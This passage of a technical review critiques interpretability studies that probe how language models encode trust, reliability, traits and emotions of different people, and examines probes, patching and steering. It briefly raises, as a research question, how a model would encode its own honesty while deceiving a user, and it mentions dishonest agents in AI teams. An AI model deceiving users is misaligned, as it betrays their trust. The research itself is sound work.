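This gives w ≈ 0.45, and the figures for the other two models are consistent with this. About 55% of the accounts are therefore high, so a classifier that always answers "high" would be right 55% of the time and have an F1 score for high accounts of 2 × 0.55 / 1.55, or 71%. The three models' best heads have F1 scores between 66% and 69%. If those scores are for the high class, as seems likely, always answering "high" would beat all three.

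The imbalance matters most for Qwen, which has 784 probes (28 layers of 28 heads). If their answers are random and independent, with an average accuracy of 50%, the chance that at least one probe reaches 61.8% is about 4%. If they instead answer "high" 70% of the time, their average accuracy rises to 52% and that chance rises to about 40%. For Llama and Mistral, the chance of reaching the reported scores stays well below 1% under either assumption.

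The results for Llama and Mistral are therefore probably not just luck, but the best head's score still overstates how much information that head contains. If all 1,024 heads had a true accuracy of 57% and independent errors, the best would score about 66.6% on a test of this size. Selecting the head on one set of accounts and testing it on another would fix this, as with the choice among labels. The study also found that the residual stream was at least as informative as the heads, and with only two readings in each of 32 layers, it offers far fewer chances for a high score by luck.

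A random split creates another problem, because each person wrote two accounts. For any account in the test set, the same person's other account has an 80% chance of being in the training set. If readers tend to trust people who write carefully, a probe could learn to recognise individual writers' styles. Putting both of a writer's accounts on the same side of the split would prevent this.

### How pleasantness can look like trust

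Half of the accounts describe good experiences and half describe bad ones, and Yeo and Jaidka asked every writer whether the experience was pleasant. Most language models can easily tell good experiences from bad ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that readers trusted 72% of the pleasant accounts and 38% of the unpleasant ones, or 55% overall. A probe that detected only pleasantness would then be right 67% of the time, about as often as the best heads. Comparing readers' ratings of the good and bad experiences would give the real percentages.

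Yeo and colleagues also trained probes for how the writers had judged their experiences. They got strong results for fairness, certainty, the writer's own responsibility and relevance to the writer's goals, which they relate to the importance of these qualities in human trust. But writers rated all four higher in good experiences. On a seven-point scale, writers whose main emotion was joy rated fairness at 6.22 on average, compared with 2.66 for those whose main emotion was disappointment. For certainty, the averages were 6.44 and 4.48.

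Class sizes offer an even simpler explanation for which probes did well. In the dataset, about 84% of the ratings for certainty and 63% of those for fairness are medium or high, compared with 48% for difficulty and 40% for control by circumstances. If the study counted these ratings as the positive class, always answering positive would produce F1 scores of 91%, 77%, 65% and 57%, respectively. Yeo and colleagues' results follow the same pattern, strong for certainty and fairness and weak for difficulty and control by circumstances.

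The labels may be hard to predict. Even after Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the ratings, the models classified only 63% to 67% of the accounts correctly. The study provides reasonable evidence that Llama and Mistral contain some information about which accounts readers will trust, though that information may be mostly about tone.

This study can't show whether a model would represent the writer in the same way for a different observer. The prompt always asks the model to act as an evaluator, the target is always the writer, and each account has one label for readers in general. The dataset includes ratings from two viewpoints, but the writers rated their experiences while the readers rated the accounts. To test whether the representation depends on the observer, the researchers would need separate ratings from several kinds of reader, such as customers and sellers, and prompts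 that present the same account to each of them.

### Trust between Katherine and Alice

Debnath and colleagues controlled the characters more tightly by writing every story about Katherine and Alice, two software engineers on the same team. For each concept, they had GPT-4o write 100 one-line stories that show it and 100 that show the opposite. In one such pairing, Alice is willing or unwilling to help Katherine with her work. They ran the stories through GPT-J-6B, averaged the activations over all the tokens in each story, and subtracted the average for the negative stories from the average for the positive ones. They then averaged the result over all 28 layers to get one vector per concept.

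Each direction of trust has its own vector, and they compared the one for Katherine's trust in Alice with the vectors for other concepts.

| Concept | Cosine with Katherine's trust in Alice |
|---|---|
| Katherine's confidence in Alice | 0.92 |
| Alice's competence | 0.85 |
| Alice's reliability | 0.77 |
| Alice's honesty | 0.74 |
| Alice's benevolence | −0.14 |
| Katherine's willingness to take a risk for Alice | −0.85 |

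Debnath and colleagues treat a cosine above 0.6 as a strong match because only a fifth of the pairs in a set of 60 general concepts exceeded it. But half of those concepts are positive, such as happiness and patience, and half are negative, such as anger and greed. Of the 1,770 pairs, 870 are both positive or both negative. If no mixed pair exceeded 0.6, then the 354 pairs that did make up about 41% of the pairs with the same tone. A cosine above 0.6 between competence and another positive concept is therefore not very remarkable.

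General positivity can produce high cosines between the vectors for concepts that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose the first number in a vector measures how pleasant the story is, the second measures trust and the third measures competence. If the vector for trust is (3, 1, 0) and the vector for competence is (3, 0, 1), their cosine is 0.9. If the first number is removed from both vectors, their cosine is 0.

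But positivity can't be the whole explanation. The stories about benevolence contrast kindness with spite, so their vector should also point in the positive direction, but its cosine with trust is slightly negative. Taking a risk to help a colleague is presumably nicer than refusing to, but the risk vector's cosine with trust is −0.85. Debnath and colleagues conclude that risk and benevolence aren't associated with trust in GPT-J the way they are in Mayer and colleagues' theory.

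The averaging may be responsible instead. In many transformers, the vector for the first token is far larger than the others. Suppose it contributes 300 along some direction unrelated to trust, and the other tokens contribute nothing. The average along this direction is then 300/10 = 30 for a story of 10 tokens and 25 for a story of 12. If stories that show trust have 10 tokens and stories that show distrust have 12, the vector for trust contains +5 of this direction. If the lengths are reversed for risk, its vector contains −5. Suppose the remaining parts of the two vectors are orthogonal and each have magnitude 2. The cosine between the vectors is then −25/(25 + 4), or −0.86, purely because the stories differ in length.

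Nobody seems to have checked whether this happened, but comparing the lengths of the stories would be a good start. Averaging over tokens also lets word choice affect the vector for trust. If GPT-4o often used "trusted" in one set of stories and "doubted" in the other, the vector partly reflects that difference.

Averaging over layers can make this worse. The residual stream carries information forward, so a difference in vocabulary at the first layer may affect all 28 layers. If information about who trusts whom first appears at layer 16, it can affect at most 13 layers. A researcher could avoid both problems by reading one layer at a time at a fixed point after the story, such as the last word of a neutral sentence about Alice.

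The similarity between Katherine's trust in Alice and Alice's trust in Katherine would be more relevant to agent-neutrality than any value in the table. The set of 60 concepts includes both, but Debnath and colleagues focus on Katherine's trust in Alice and do not discuss its similarity to the reverse. A high cosine could mean that GPT-J uses one direction for trust regardless of who trusts whom, or only that both sets of stories are pleasant. A low cosine could come from the order of the names. Reversing the relationship also changes the observer and the target at once, so the comparison can't show what happens when only the observer changes.

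Adding two more colleagues, Carol and Dan, would allow more informative comparisons with Katherine's trust in Alice. Carol's trust in Alice has the same target but a different observer, while Katherine's trust in Carol has the same observer but a different target. Carol's trust in Dan involves neither Katherine nor Alice, so it would show how similar any two trust vectors are because of tone and wording alone.

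The stories would still need to separate Alice's conduct from Katherine's opinion of it. GPT-J might have learned only that "Katherine trusts Alice" describes a good relationship, which is little evidence that Alice deserves the trust. Alice could have repaid all her loans or none, and Katherine could trust her or not, which gives four kinds of story. A code for Alice's reliability should match her repayment record in all four, and still match it when Carol replaces Katherine.

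## Reading the activations when several people are present

A story about trust has at least two people, and a network has to track which traits belong to whom. "Alice is honest and Bob is a liar" contains the same words as "Bob is honest and Alice is a liar", so a network that recorded only which traits had come up would represent both sentences the same way. Researchers call matching each trait to its owner the binding problem. How a network solves it affects where in the activations to probe for Alice's reliability, and whether the probe might pick up Bob's instead.

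### Keeping each trait with its owner

If a text describes Alice as honest and Bob as a liar, a transformer can store "liar" in the vectors for the words about Bob. To answer a later question about Bob, it has to find those vectors again. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2024) found that models do this with labels called binding ID vectors. The activations for "Alice" and "honest" might both contain the label "first pair", and those for "Bob" and "liar" the label "second pair". The labels often transfer from one task to another, so they seem to be a fairly general way of tracking which attribute belongs to which person.

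Swapping the labels tests whether a model relies on them. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses inputs that list two name-attribute pairs and then repeat one of the names. The researchers averaged the activations at the repeated name, separately for names from the first pair and names from the second. For a name from the first pair, they then subtracted the first average and added the second. A model that relies on the label should then give the other entity's attribute. They computed the averages from half of the names and tested on the other half, so the result couldn't depend on particular names. In a story about trust, a successful swap would make the model call Alice a liar without changing how it represents lying.

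Labels of this kind often reflect the order in which the text mentions people. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), they become unreliable for items in the middle of a long list, and models compensate with other mechanisms, such as finding a person through the thing the text pairs them with. The same study traced where the label goes in a task about which box holds an object. Accuracy fell from 98% to 37% when the last token was blocked from attending to the object's name in the question, and to 6% when the token after the name was blocked too. The model therefore gets most of the information it needs through the name in the question, so that name and the token after it are good places to put a probe.

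The order of mention can also confound a probe. If the unreliable person comes first in every training story, the probe may learn to detect the first pair mentioned rather than unreliability. Each character should come first equally often.

### Eight characters in one list

Bogdan and Lindsey wanted to know whether a single token can contain the traits of several people at once. They wrote 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters for a story, in four sentences each. Each description implies one of 15 traits, such as honest, brave, patient or calm, without naming it. They ran the prompts through Qwen3-32B and recorded the residual stream in layer 45 of 64 at the period ending each sentence. This gave 32 vectors per prompt.

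An ordinary probe has one set of weights, so it assumes that the model encodes "honest" the same way everywhere. Bogdan and Lindsey's multi-slot probe has several sets, called slots, and learns which of them to use for each character. Let h be the vector at one period, e the character in question and k the number of a slot. The probe works in three steps:

routing weights: α = softmax(Rₑᵀh)

slot scores: zₖ = Wₖᵀh

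prediction: p = softmax(α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + αₖzₖ)

The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The weights Rₑ are specific to one character and set how much to rely on each slot. The weights Wₖ are specific to one slot and give every trait a score. All the characters share the same slots. Training adjusts both kinds of weights together to predict the trait of every character described so far, without specifying what each slot should be for.

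Suppose the probe has two slots and two traits, and the vector comes from the description of Bob, who follows Alice in the list. The first slot scores "honest" 0 and "brave" 3, and the second scores "honest" 3 and "brave" 0. If Bob's routing weights are 0.9 and 0.1, his combined scores are 0.3 for "honest" and 2.7 for "brave", which the softmax turns into a 92% probability that he is brave. If Alice's routing weights are 0.1 and 0.9, the same vector gives a 92% probability that she is honest.

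The trained probe developed this same division, with a "current-entity" slot for the character being described and a "prior-entity" slot for the one before. The probe was almost always right about the current character and often right about the previous one, but did worse on characters further back, except for the first in the list.

The accuracy with different numbers of slots shows how much the current and previous characters matter. The probe makes 144 predictions across a prompt. At each of four periods per description, it predicts one trait during the first description, two during the second and so on. Of these predictions, 32 are about the current character and 28 about the previous one. A probe that always predicted the current character's trait correctly and guessed the rest at random would score (32 + 112/15)/144, or 27%. If it also always predicted the previous character's trait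 correctly, it would score (60 + 84/15)/144, or 46%. The actual scores were 29.7% with one slot and 47.0% with two. A third slot raised the score to 54.2%, partly by capturing the first character, and a fourth raised it to 56.3%. Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B also gained at least about 15 points from the second slot.

Bogdan and Lindsey found that the two slots differ in geometry as well as in their weights, which correlated at only 0.11. In a representational similarity analysis, the slots' patterns of similarity among the traits correlated at only 0.34, so the prior-entity slot isn't simply a rotated copy of the current-entity slot.

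### No fixed slot for the user or the assistant

A chatbot might have a special place for what it learns about the user, or about itself. To look for one, Bogdan and Lindsey had the user and the assistant take turns describing characters. The same two slots appeared. Another slot held characters that the current speaker had described earlier, so it switched between the user's characters and the assistant's with each turn, as "mine" switches between players in the Othello network. The user's characters did remain readable somewhat longer than the assistant's.

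In another version, the assistant and the user each described themselves in one of their turns. Qwen3-32B encoded these traits in the same slots as everyone else's, and Llama-3.3-70B and the larger Qwen3-235B didn't treat self-descriptions differently either.

This result is weak evidence about how a model represents itself, including how it would encode its own honesty while deceiving a user. The self-descriptions came from the same pool as the descriptions of others, with the grammar changed, so the assistant might report that it wakes at dawn without an alarm. A model could reasonably treat that as a line in a game.

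Models can still distinguish the two parties. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, had Qwen 3.5 9B comment on 720 conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They subtracted the average activation for the assistant's comments from the average for the user's. Steering along the resulting direction made the model's messages shorter and more casual, like those of real users. This direction identifies the role the model is writing in, not the traits of the person in that role, so it is compatible with Bogdan and Lindsey's finding that both parties share the same slots.

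### What the model uses each slot for

A token in Bob's description contains a copy of Alice's trait, but the model might never use it. Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether it does with short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." For each question, they changed either the activations in Alice's sentence or the copy of Alice's trait in Bob's sentence.

| Question | Alice's own sentence | Copy in Bob's sentence |
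|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Affects the answer | Affects the answer |
| Do any neighbours in the list have opposite traits? | Unclear | Affects the answer |
| Is anyone in the list tall? | Affects the answer | Almost no effect |
| What is the tall character's name? | Affects the answer | Almost no effect |

For the question about whether anyone is tall, they started with a list in which Alice is funny and nobody is tall. They then replaced the activations of Alice's sentence with those from a list in which she is tall, which made the model more likely to answer "yes". Doing the same for Bob's sentence had almost no effect, even though a probe could have read Alice's height from the activations copied from that list. For the question about opposites, they steered Bob's sentence so that the copied trait conflicted with his own. This made "yes" more likely, and steering the other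 way made it less likely. The entry is "unclear" because steering Alice's sentence raised the chance of "yes" in both directions, which suggests that it mostly disrupted the model.

Judgements about trust can concern one person ("Is Alice honest?") or a pair ("Will Alice and Bob get along?"). If the same pattern holds for reliability, a probe that reads Alice's honesty from Bob's sentence picks up information that could matter for the question about the pair but not for the one about Alice alone.

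Models have more trouble when one word has to encode facts about two people. Bogdan and Lindsey gave them sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", then asked who does what. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and several much larger models also made frequent mistakes, though Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded. Even 75% would be a weak score, because a model that linked only one person to each object could get half of the questions right and guess the rest. Most models were almost perfect when each person had their own sentence. Texts for a reliability probe should therefore avoid sentences such as "Alice trusts and Bob distrusts Carol", because the probe might fail only because the model misread the grammar.

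### Emotions on each speaker's turns

Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar division for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it, without using the word for that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion, from the 50th token of each story onward, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral text varies. This gave them one vector for each emotion.

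Stories about one character can't show whose emotion a vector represents, so the researchers also generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant. They assigned each party a random emotion, so an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. They then calculated four sets of vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn it was.

| | On the human's turns | On the assistant's turns |
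|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker vectors were very similar to each other, and so were the two other-speaker vectors, but the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular. If the model stored emotions by person, the two vectors in each row would match. When the human stops talking and the assistant starts, the representation of the human's anger moves from the present-speaker direction to the other-speaker direction.

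The researchers then replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" and recalculated the vectors, both from plain transcripts and transcripts the assistant presented as a story. Both versions gave vectors similar to the originals, so the identity of the two people seems to make little difference.

The other-speaker vectors also contain information about the listener. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the assistant with the vector for an afraid other speaker, it offered reassurance, and when they used the vector for an angry other speaker, it apologised. The angry other-speaker vector was most similar to the present-speaker vectors for sorry (a cosine of 0.36), guilty (0.34) and docile (0.33). Some of this could come from the dialogues, because the model that wrote them may have followed its instructions better when the two speakers' emotions made a natural pair.

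A direction for "the other speaker is unreliable" could likewise encode both the other person's record and the present speaker's wariness, which is the observer's contribution in Kenny's social relations model. To separate the two, a researcher could include listeners who don't mind unreliable people or who haven't noticed the lies.

### Why the two studies disagree about geometry

Both studies found different directions for the two roles, but their results differ on whether the roles share a geometry. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the pattern of similarities among all 171 emotions was much the same in every set of vectors. Bogdan and Lindsey's correlation of 0.34 suggests that the two roles' geometries are much less alike.

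The choice of traits may explain much of this. Bogdan and Lindsey picked 15 traits that were distinct in meaning, so no two of them should be especially close. Emotions include near-synonyms such as "scared" and "frightened" as well as opposites such as "happy" and "sad". Suppose that in each study the two roles have the same true geometry, but each measured similarity contains random error with a variance of 2. If the true similarities have a variance of 1 among distinct traits and 10 among emotions, the expected correlation between the roles is 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33, for traits and 10/(10 + 2), or 0.83, for emotions. The variances are invented, but the two results could differ in this way even if the roles share the same geometry in both studies.

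The studies also used different methods, models and layers. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged activations, while Bogdan and Lindsey used the weights of a classifier, which depend on whatever helps to tell the traits apart, including how the rest of the activations vary. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. *Emotion Vectors in Open-Source LLMs* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found that one small model, Gemma-4-E4B, strongly encoded how pleasant an emotion is in its early layers but much less in its later ones.

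A shared geometry among emotions may not be very informative. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, recovered most of the arrangement of the story-based vectors in Gemma-2-27B, a model not trained as an assistant. Much of that arrangement was already present in the model's fixed token vectors, before any layer had processed them. Two codes could therefore have similar geometries just because both inherit the relations among words. A better test for reliability would use the same vocabulary to describe many characters who differ by degrees, for example in how many of ten promises they kept.

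### A probe that looks neutral but isn't

Codes that depend on a role can make a probe look agent-neutral. Suppose a network stores how reliable the present speaker is along a direction u, and how reliable the other person is along a perpendicular direction v. Let p be +1 if the present speaker is reliable and −1 if not, and let o be the same for the other person. The activation is then:

h = p × u + o × v

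A researcher writes texts in which Alice's reliability varies and the other person has no record, so the other person's value is 0. Alice speaks in half of the texts and listens in the other half. The researcher trains one probe on all of them, and it learns to add the readings along u and v. The sum is p + 0 when Alice speaks and 0 + o when she listens, so it equals her value in both cases. The probe is therefore right 100% of the time in both roles, and the researcher might conclude that the network has an agent-neutral code for reliability.

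Now let the other person's reliability vary independently of Alice's.

| Present speaker | Other person | Probe's sum | Verdict on the present speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliable | 2 | Right |
| Reliable | Unreliable | 0 | Right half the time |
| Unreliable | Reliable | 0 | Right half the time |
| Unreliable | Unreliable | −2 | Right |

The probe's accuracy falls to 75% for both the current speaker and the other person. It was detecting whether anyone in the conversation was reliable. This error would be dangerous in a team of AI agents, because an honest agent would raise a dishonest agent's score.

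Cross-frame transfer, training in one role and testing in the other, exposes the problem sooner. A probe trained only on texts in which Alice speaks learns to read u. When Alice is listening to someone with no record, the reading along u is always 0, so the probe's accuracy is at chance, 50%. If the speaker's reliability varies independently, the reading follows the speaker and matches Alice's trait half the time, so accuracy is still 50%. Pooling the two roles for training hid this failure because the probe could learn both directions at once.

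When each text includes two people, the researcher can also compare the probe's output with each person's traits. For example, the researcher could train a probe for Alice's reliability on texts in which Alice speaks and Bob listens, then test it on texts in which Bob speaks and Alice listens.

| What the network stores | Accuracy for Alice | Accuracy for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The trait of whoever is speaking | 50% | 100% |
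| Everyone's traits along one direction, without owners | 75% | 75% |
| Alice's trait along the same direction in both roles | 100% | 50% |

A role-relative code and a code that is missing when Alice listens would both give 50% accuracy for Alice, so her accuracy alone can't distinguish them. The 100% accuracy for Bob shows that the code is role-relative. The last row needs a further check, because a code for "the first person mentioned is unreliable" would produce the same numbers if Alice always came first.

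*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports one of the clearest examples of successful transfer. The researchers had a model adopt seven personas, one of them a slacker, and trained a separate linear probe for each to predict how much that persona valued various tasks. They then tested each probe on the other six personas. A probe will have some success on a new persona if the two personas like the same tasks. If their preferences correlate at 0.6, for instance, a probe that perfectly reported the first persona's preferences would still score 0.6 on the second. The researchers therefore subtracted this correlation from the probe's score, and the result was positive for every pair. The probes' predictions adjusted to the new persona, so the transferred code was role-relative, closer to "the present persona wants this" than to "the slacker wants this".

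The probes transferred even though their weights pointed in rather different directions, and the slacker's were almost perpendicular to all the others. This can happen when activations vary much more along some directions than along others. Suppose they vary independently along three axes, with a standard deviation of 10 on the first and 1 on the other two. One probe has weights (1, 3, 0) and another has (1, 0, 3). The cosine between them is only 0.1, but the first axis accounts for most of the variance in both scores, so the scores correlate at 100/109, or 0.92.

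A low similarity between two probes' weights therefore cannot replace a transfer test, and that includes the correlation of 0.11 between Bogdan and Lindsey's slots. The jump in accuracy from one slot to two is better evidence that the slots are separate, because a probe could not tell Alice's trait from Bob's at the same token if the model stored both in exactly the same way. A simpler check would be to apply the current-entity weights directly to the previous character.

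### What reuse across roles leaves open

Both studies found codes that the model reuses for anyone who fills a role. This counts against one kind of observer-relative code, in which the model has special directions for itself or for the user. A probe for the current speaker's reliability might well work on characters, users and assistants alike. But the codes aren't agent-neutral, because the direction that encodes a person's trait changes with the person's role.

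Neither study varied the observer, so we can't tell from them whether a model uses the same direction for "the person now described is unreliable" for both Bob's and Carol's descriptions, or adjusts the reading for each of them. To test this, a researcher would have to keep Alice in one role and change who is judging her.

These methods might also have missed a lasting code. The most promising lead is the first character in the list, whose trait stayed readable to the end. In the conversations, one slot represented the first character on both the user's and the assistant's turns, so this code seems to depend not on who is speaking but on who is listed first, which is also a role. If Alice's trait faded like the others' when she was moved to third place, the code would be tied to the position rather than to her.

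Sofroniew and colleagues searched directly for a lasting representation of a character's emotion, one that a probe could detect at every token, even when the character is talking about something else. They trained one probe to choose among 15 emotions, using a combined set of five kinds of dialogue. Each dialogue had an introduction that stated the character's emotion.

| What the character does | Accuracy (chance is 7%) |
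|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71% |
| Hides it | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story with a different emotion | 76% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 83% |

Despite these promising scores, the researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. When they ran it on ordinary documents, it responded only weakly, and the passages it responded to most strongly had little emotion in them.

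The way the researchers made the dialogues supports this. In four of the five kinds, a model wrote the character's lines after being given the character's emotion, so the wording could have hinted at it. For the neutral topics, they added a new introduction to existing conversations, and accuracy was much lower, at 39%. That is still well above chance, but it could come from the model attending to the introduction, which names the emotion.

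### Judgements that appear only on demand

A model may not need a lasting record of Alice, since attention lets it return to earlier text. Sofroniew and colleagues saw signs of this in 16 texts that began with a sentence like "Person A is calm but Person B is angry" and later mentioned both people again. When the text returned to the calm person, the vector for "calm" was weak in the early layers and grew stronger in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed weak. The model had apparently retrieved that person's emotion from the earlier sentence.

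Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested the same idea with objects in boxes. A text lists the contents of seven boxes, describes objects going in and out, and ends with "Box 1 contains the". The researchers probed CodeLlama-13B at the last word. Probes trained to identify which box held each object were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text (chance was about 12%). Probes trained to identify whether an object was in Box 1 were right nearly 90% of the time (chance was 50%). The model had gathered the contents of the box it was asked about without tracking the contents of every box. A probe for Bob's reliability might similarly fail at the end of a question about Alice, even if the model could answer the same question about Bob.

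This way of keeping track also causes mistakes. When the text said that someone had removed an object from a box, the model attached a tag that suppressed the object's name everywhere, including for other boxes. If a model handled reputations like this, reading that Bob no longer thinks Alice is a liar might make it less likely to say that Carol thinks so. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to test.

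*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a lookup can happen. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a different drink, and Llama-3-70B is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The model first attaches order labels, such as "first character" and "first object", to each drink. To answer the question, it uses these labels to find the relevant drink, then retrieves the drink itself.

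The researchers demonstrated the two steps by copying the activation at the last token from one story into another. In one example, the correct answer was "tea" in the source story and "coffee" in the receiving story. When they copied the activation after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so they had copied the answer itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the receiving story but the wrong answer for both. At that stage, the activation contained only the instruction to look up the first drink.

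If the model looks up reliability in the same way, the results will depend on which layer is probed. A probe at layer 40 might find only a pointer to Alice's record, while one at layer 60 might find a judgement of Alice. Poor results at layer 40 would then be no evidence either way about whether the judgement is agent-neutral.

An agent-neutral encoding can be temporary. Suppose several texts give the same facts about Alice and end with a question about her reliability, asked by Bob in one, Carol in another and the user in a third. If the model looks up the same facts each time and places Alice at the same point along the same direction, it has an agent-neutral representation while the question is active. If it looks up the facts but weighs them differently depending on who asks, the representation depends on the observer, even though the stored facts don't.

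A researcher could distinguish these cases by training a probe at the end of Bob's questions and testing it, without retraining, at the end of Carol's. Each text would include a second person whose reliability varies independently of Alice's. The questions should call for different kinds of answer, such as a number, a yes or no, or a choice between two people. Otherwise the probe might transfer only because it detects the word the model is about to produce.

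## Checking that a reliability probe reads reliability and that the model uses it

A probe can predict reliability labels without reading reliability. It may have memorised which label goes with each name, or it may detect the word the model is about to produce. Even a probe that reads reliability may have found information the model never uses. In their study of news outlets, Liao and Cao ran more checks for these problems than the other studies of trust did, so their results are a good guide to what each check can establish.

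### The outlets and the score

Liao and Cao's screenshots showed six articles on non-political subjects, such as a reservoir and a telescope, each under eight mastheads. The researchers asked their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source, and told it to answer "Yes" or "No". The credibility score is the difference between the raw scores (logits) that the model gives the two words:

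credibility = logit(Yes) − logit(No)

This difference is the log of the odds of "Yes" against "No". The +6.32 for *The New York Times* means odds of about 556 to 1 in favour of "Yes", and the −4.59 for the *National Enquirer* means odds of about 98 to 1 against it. The range is 10.91 in log-odds.

The professional ratings behind the rank correlation of 0.88 come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. If d is the difference between an outlet's two ranks and n is the number of outlets, the correlation is:

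ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The model ranks *The New York Times* first and Reuters second, and the *Daily Mail* fifth and *The Sun* seventh. The raters reverse the order within each pair. The squared differences sum to 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/504, or 0.88.

With only eight outlets, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. The outlets also fall into two obvious groups, four reputable outlets (*The New York Times*, Reuters, *The Guardian* and the BBC) and four tabloids. Ranking the reputable group above the tabloids, with random order within each group, would give an average correlation of 0.76. The result is good evidence that the model separates reputable outlets from tabloids, but weak evidence that it ranks outlets accurately within each group.

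The order also depends on the wording of the question. Liao and Cao tried four other versions. Two of them, about reliability and factual accuracy, produced orders that correlated with the original at 0.88. The orders from a version about trust and one with the meaning reversed correlated with it at only about 0.5. Translating the articles and the question into Spanish or Chinese changed the order much less, with a correlation of 0.98.

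### Names, layouts and the score itself

A linear probe trained to separate the four reputable outlets from the four tabloids separated them perfectly at every layer, including the first. This is suspicious because the model has done very little processing by then, so the probe might have learned eight names and a label for each.

A control task tests for this by replacing the real labels with arbitrary ones. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced the method in 2019, giving every word type a random label so that a probe could succeed only by memorising (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026). A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Liao and Cao gave each outlet an arbitrary fixed label, and their probes got 64% right on average, a selectivity of 36 points. The probes could therefore memorise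 names to some extent, so their perfect scores on the real labels don't show that the first layer represents credibility.

Leaving out one outlet at a time, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with countries, is a stricter test because the probe can't rely on memorised names. But the simple probe still scored at or near its maximum. I suspect this was because the reputable outlets always appeared in a broadsheet layout and the tabloids in a tabloid layout, so a probe could classify an unseen outlet from its layout. The control task wouldn't reveal this, because its arbitrary labels were mixed within each layout.

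Liao and Cao then trained probes to predict the credibility score instead of the group, leaving out one outlet each time. These probes did best at layer 19 of 28, where they explained 79% of the variation in the score (R² = 0.79).

The layout can't account for all of this. Suppose a probe recognised only the layout and predicted the average score of the other three outlets that shared it. It would predict 5.51 for the BBC, which scored 3.91, and 0.63 for the *National Enquirer*, which scored −4.59. Across all eight outlets, its R² would be about 0.49. By the measure that Garg applied to maps, the real probe recovers (0.79 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 59%, of the variation that the layout leaves unexplained. This is reasonable evidence that layer 19 contains a graded estimate that extends to outlets outside the probe's training data.

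However, the probe's target was the model's own "Yes" or "No" score, so an R² of 0.79 shows only that the activations predict the model's answer, which may differ from how credible an outlet is. The weaker results at other layers don't show that the information is missing there, because a failed linear probe shows only that the property isn't linearly readable at the point probed (*Excess Separability*, 2026).

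### What copying activations shows

For activation patching, Liao and Cao copied the last token's activation from a donor image into the model's run on a recipient image, one layer at a time, and calculated:

transfer = (patched score − recipient's score) / (donor's score − recipient's score)

The donor was the *Daily Mail* and the recipient was the *National Enquirer*. Both appeared in the tabloid layout with the same articles, so only the masthead differed. Their average scores were 1.48 and −4.59, a gap of 6.07. The last column below shows the score each transfer implies for the patched *Enquirer* page.

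| Layer | Transfer | Implied score |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.03 | −4.41 |
| 18 | 0.05 | −4.29 |
| 19 | 0.37 | −2.34 |
| 20 | 0.54 | −1.31 |
| 21 | 0.85 | +0.57 |
| 24 | 0.90 | +0.87 |
| 28 | 1.00 | +1.48 |

By layer 21, the patch makes the model classify the *Enquirer* page as credible. The value at layer 28 has to be 1, because the model computes its answer only from the last token's final activation. The layer where the rise begins is more informative. Before layer 19, the last token has almost no influence on how the two outlets' scores differ, but the information could already be present at the masthead tokens. Patching the last token shows when the information arrives there, which may be later than when the model first computes it.

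The layer where the rise begins also varies. In a second set of comparisons, using articles of different quality, the transfer from changing the outlet was already 0.46 at layer 18. In another model, InternVL3-8B, the rise began at a similar relative depth, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

The patch copies everything that differs between the two activations, including any information about the outlet's name. Later layers might receive the name *Daily Mail* and compute the credibility from that, much as Llama-3-70B sometimes received only an instruction to look up the first drink in Prakash and colleagues' stories. Asking the patched model which newspaper it was reading would help to check this. If it named the *Daily Mail*, the patch would have moved the outlet's identity and not just a judgement of it.

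### Steering the model and telling it what to do

To see whether the outlet can override the evidence in an article, Liao and Cao wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cites named sources and public records, and the other has warning signs such as anonymous sources and sensational wording.

| Average credibility score | Well-sourced article | Article with warning signs |
|---|---|---|
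| Reputable outlets | +4.87 | +1.58 |
| Tabloids | −1.00 | −4.21 |

The outlet determines whether the model answers "Yes" or "No", and its effect is 1.79 times that of the article's quality. The model can tell the articles apart, though. When it was asked whether an article cites specific sources, its answers depended on the text and hardly at all on the masthead.

To steer the model, Liao and Cao trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They picked a direction that was strongly active for outlets with low scores and added it to the activations for the reputable outlets. Among articles with warning signs, the gap in scores between reputable outlets and tabloids fell 41%, from 5.79 to 3.44. The model kept 75% of its sensitivity to the article's quality. Adding the direction also lowered the scores of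 outlets not used to choose it, such as NPR and Al Jazeera, though the effect was 61% as large.

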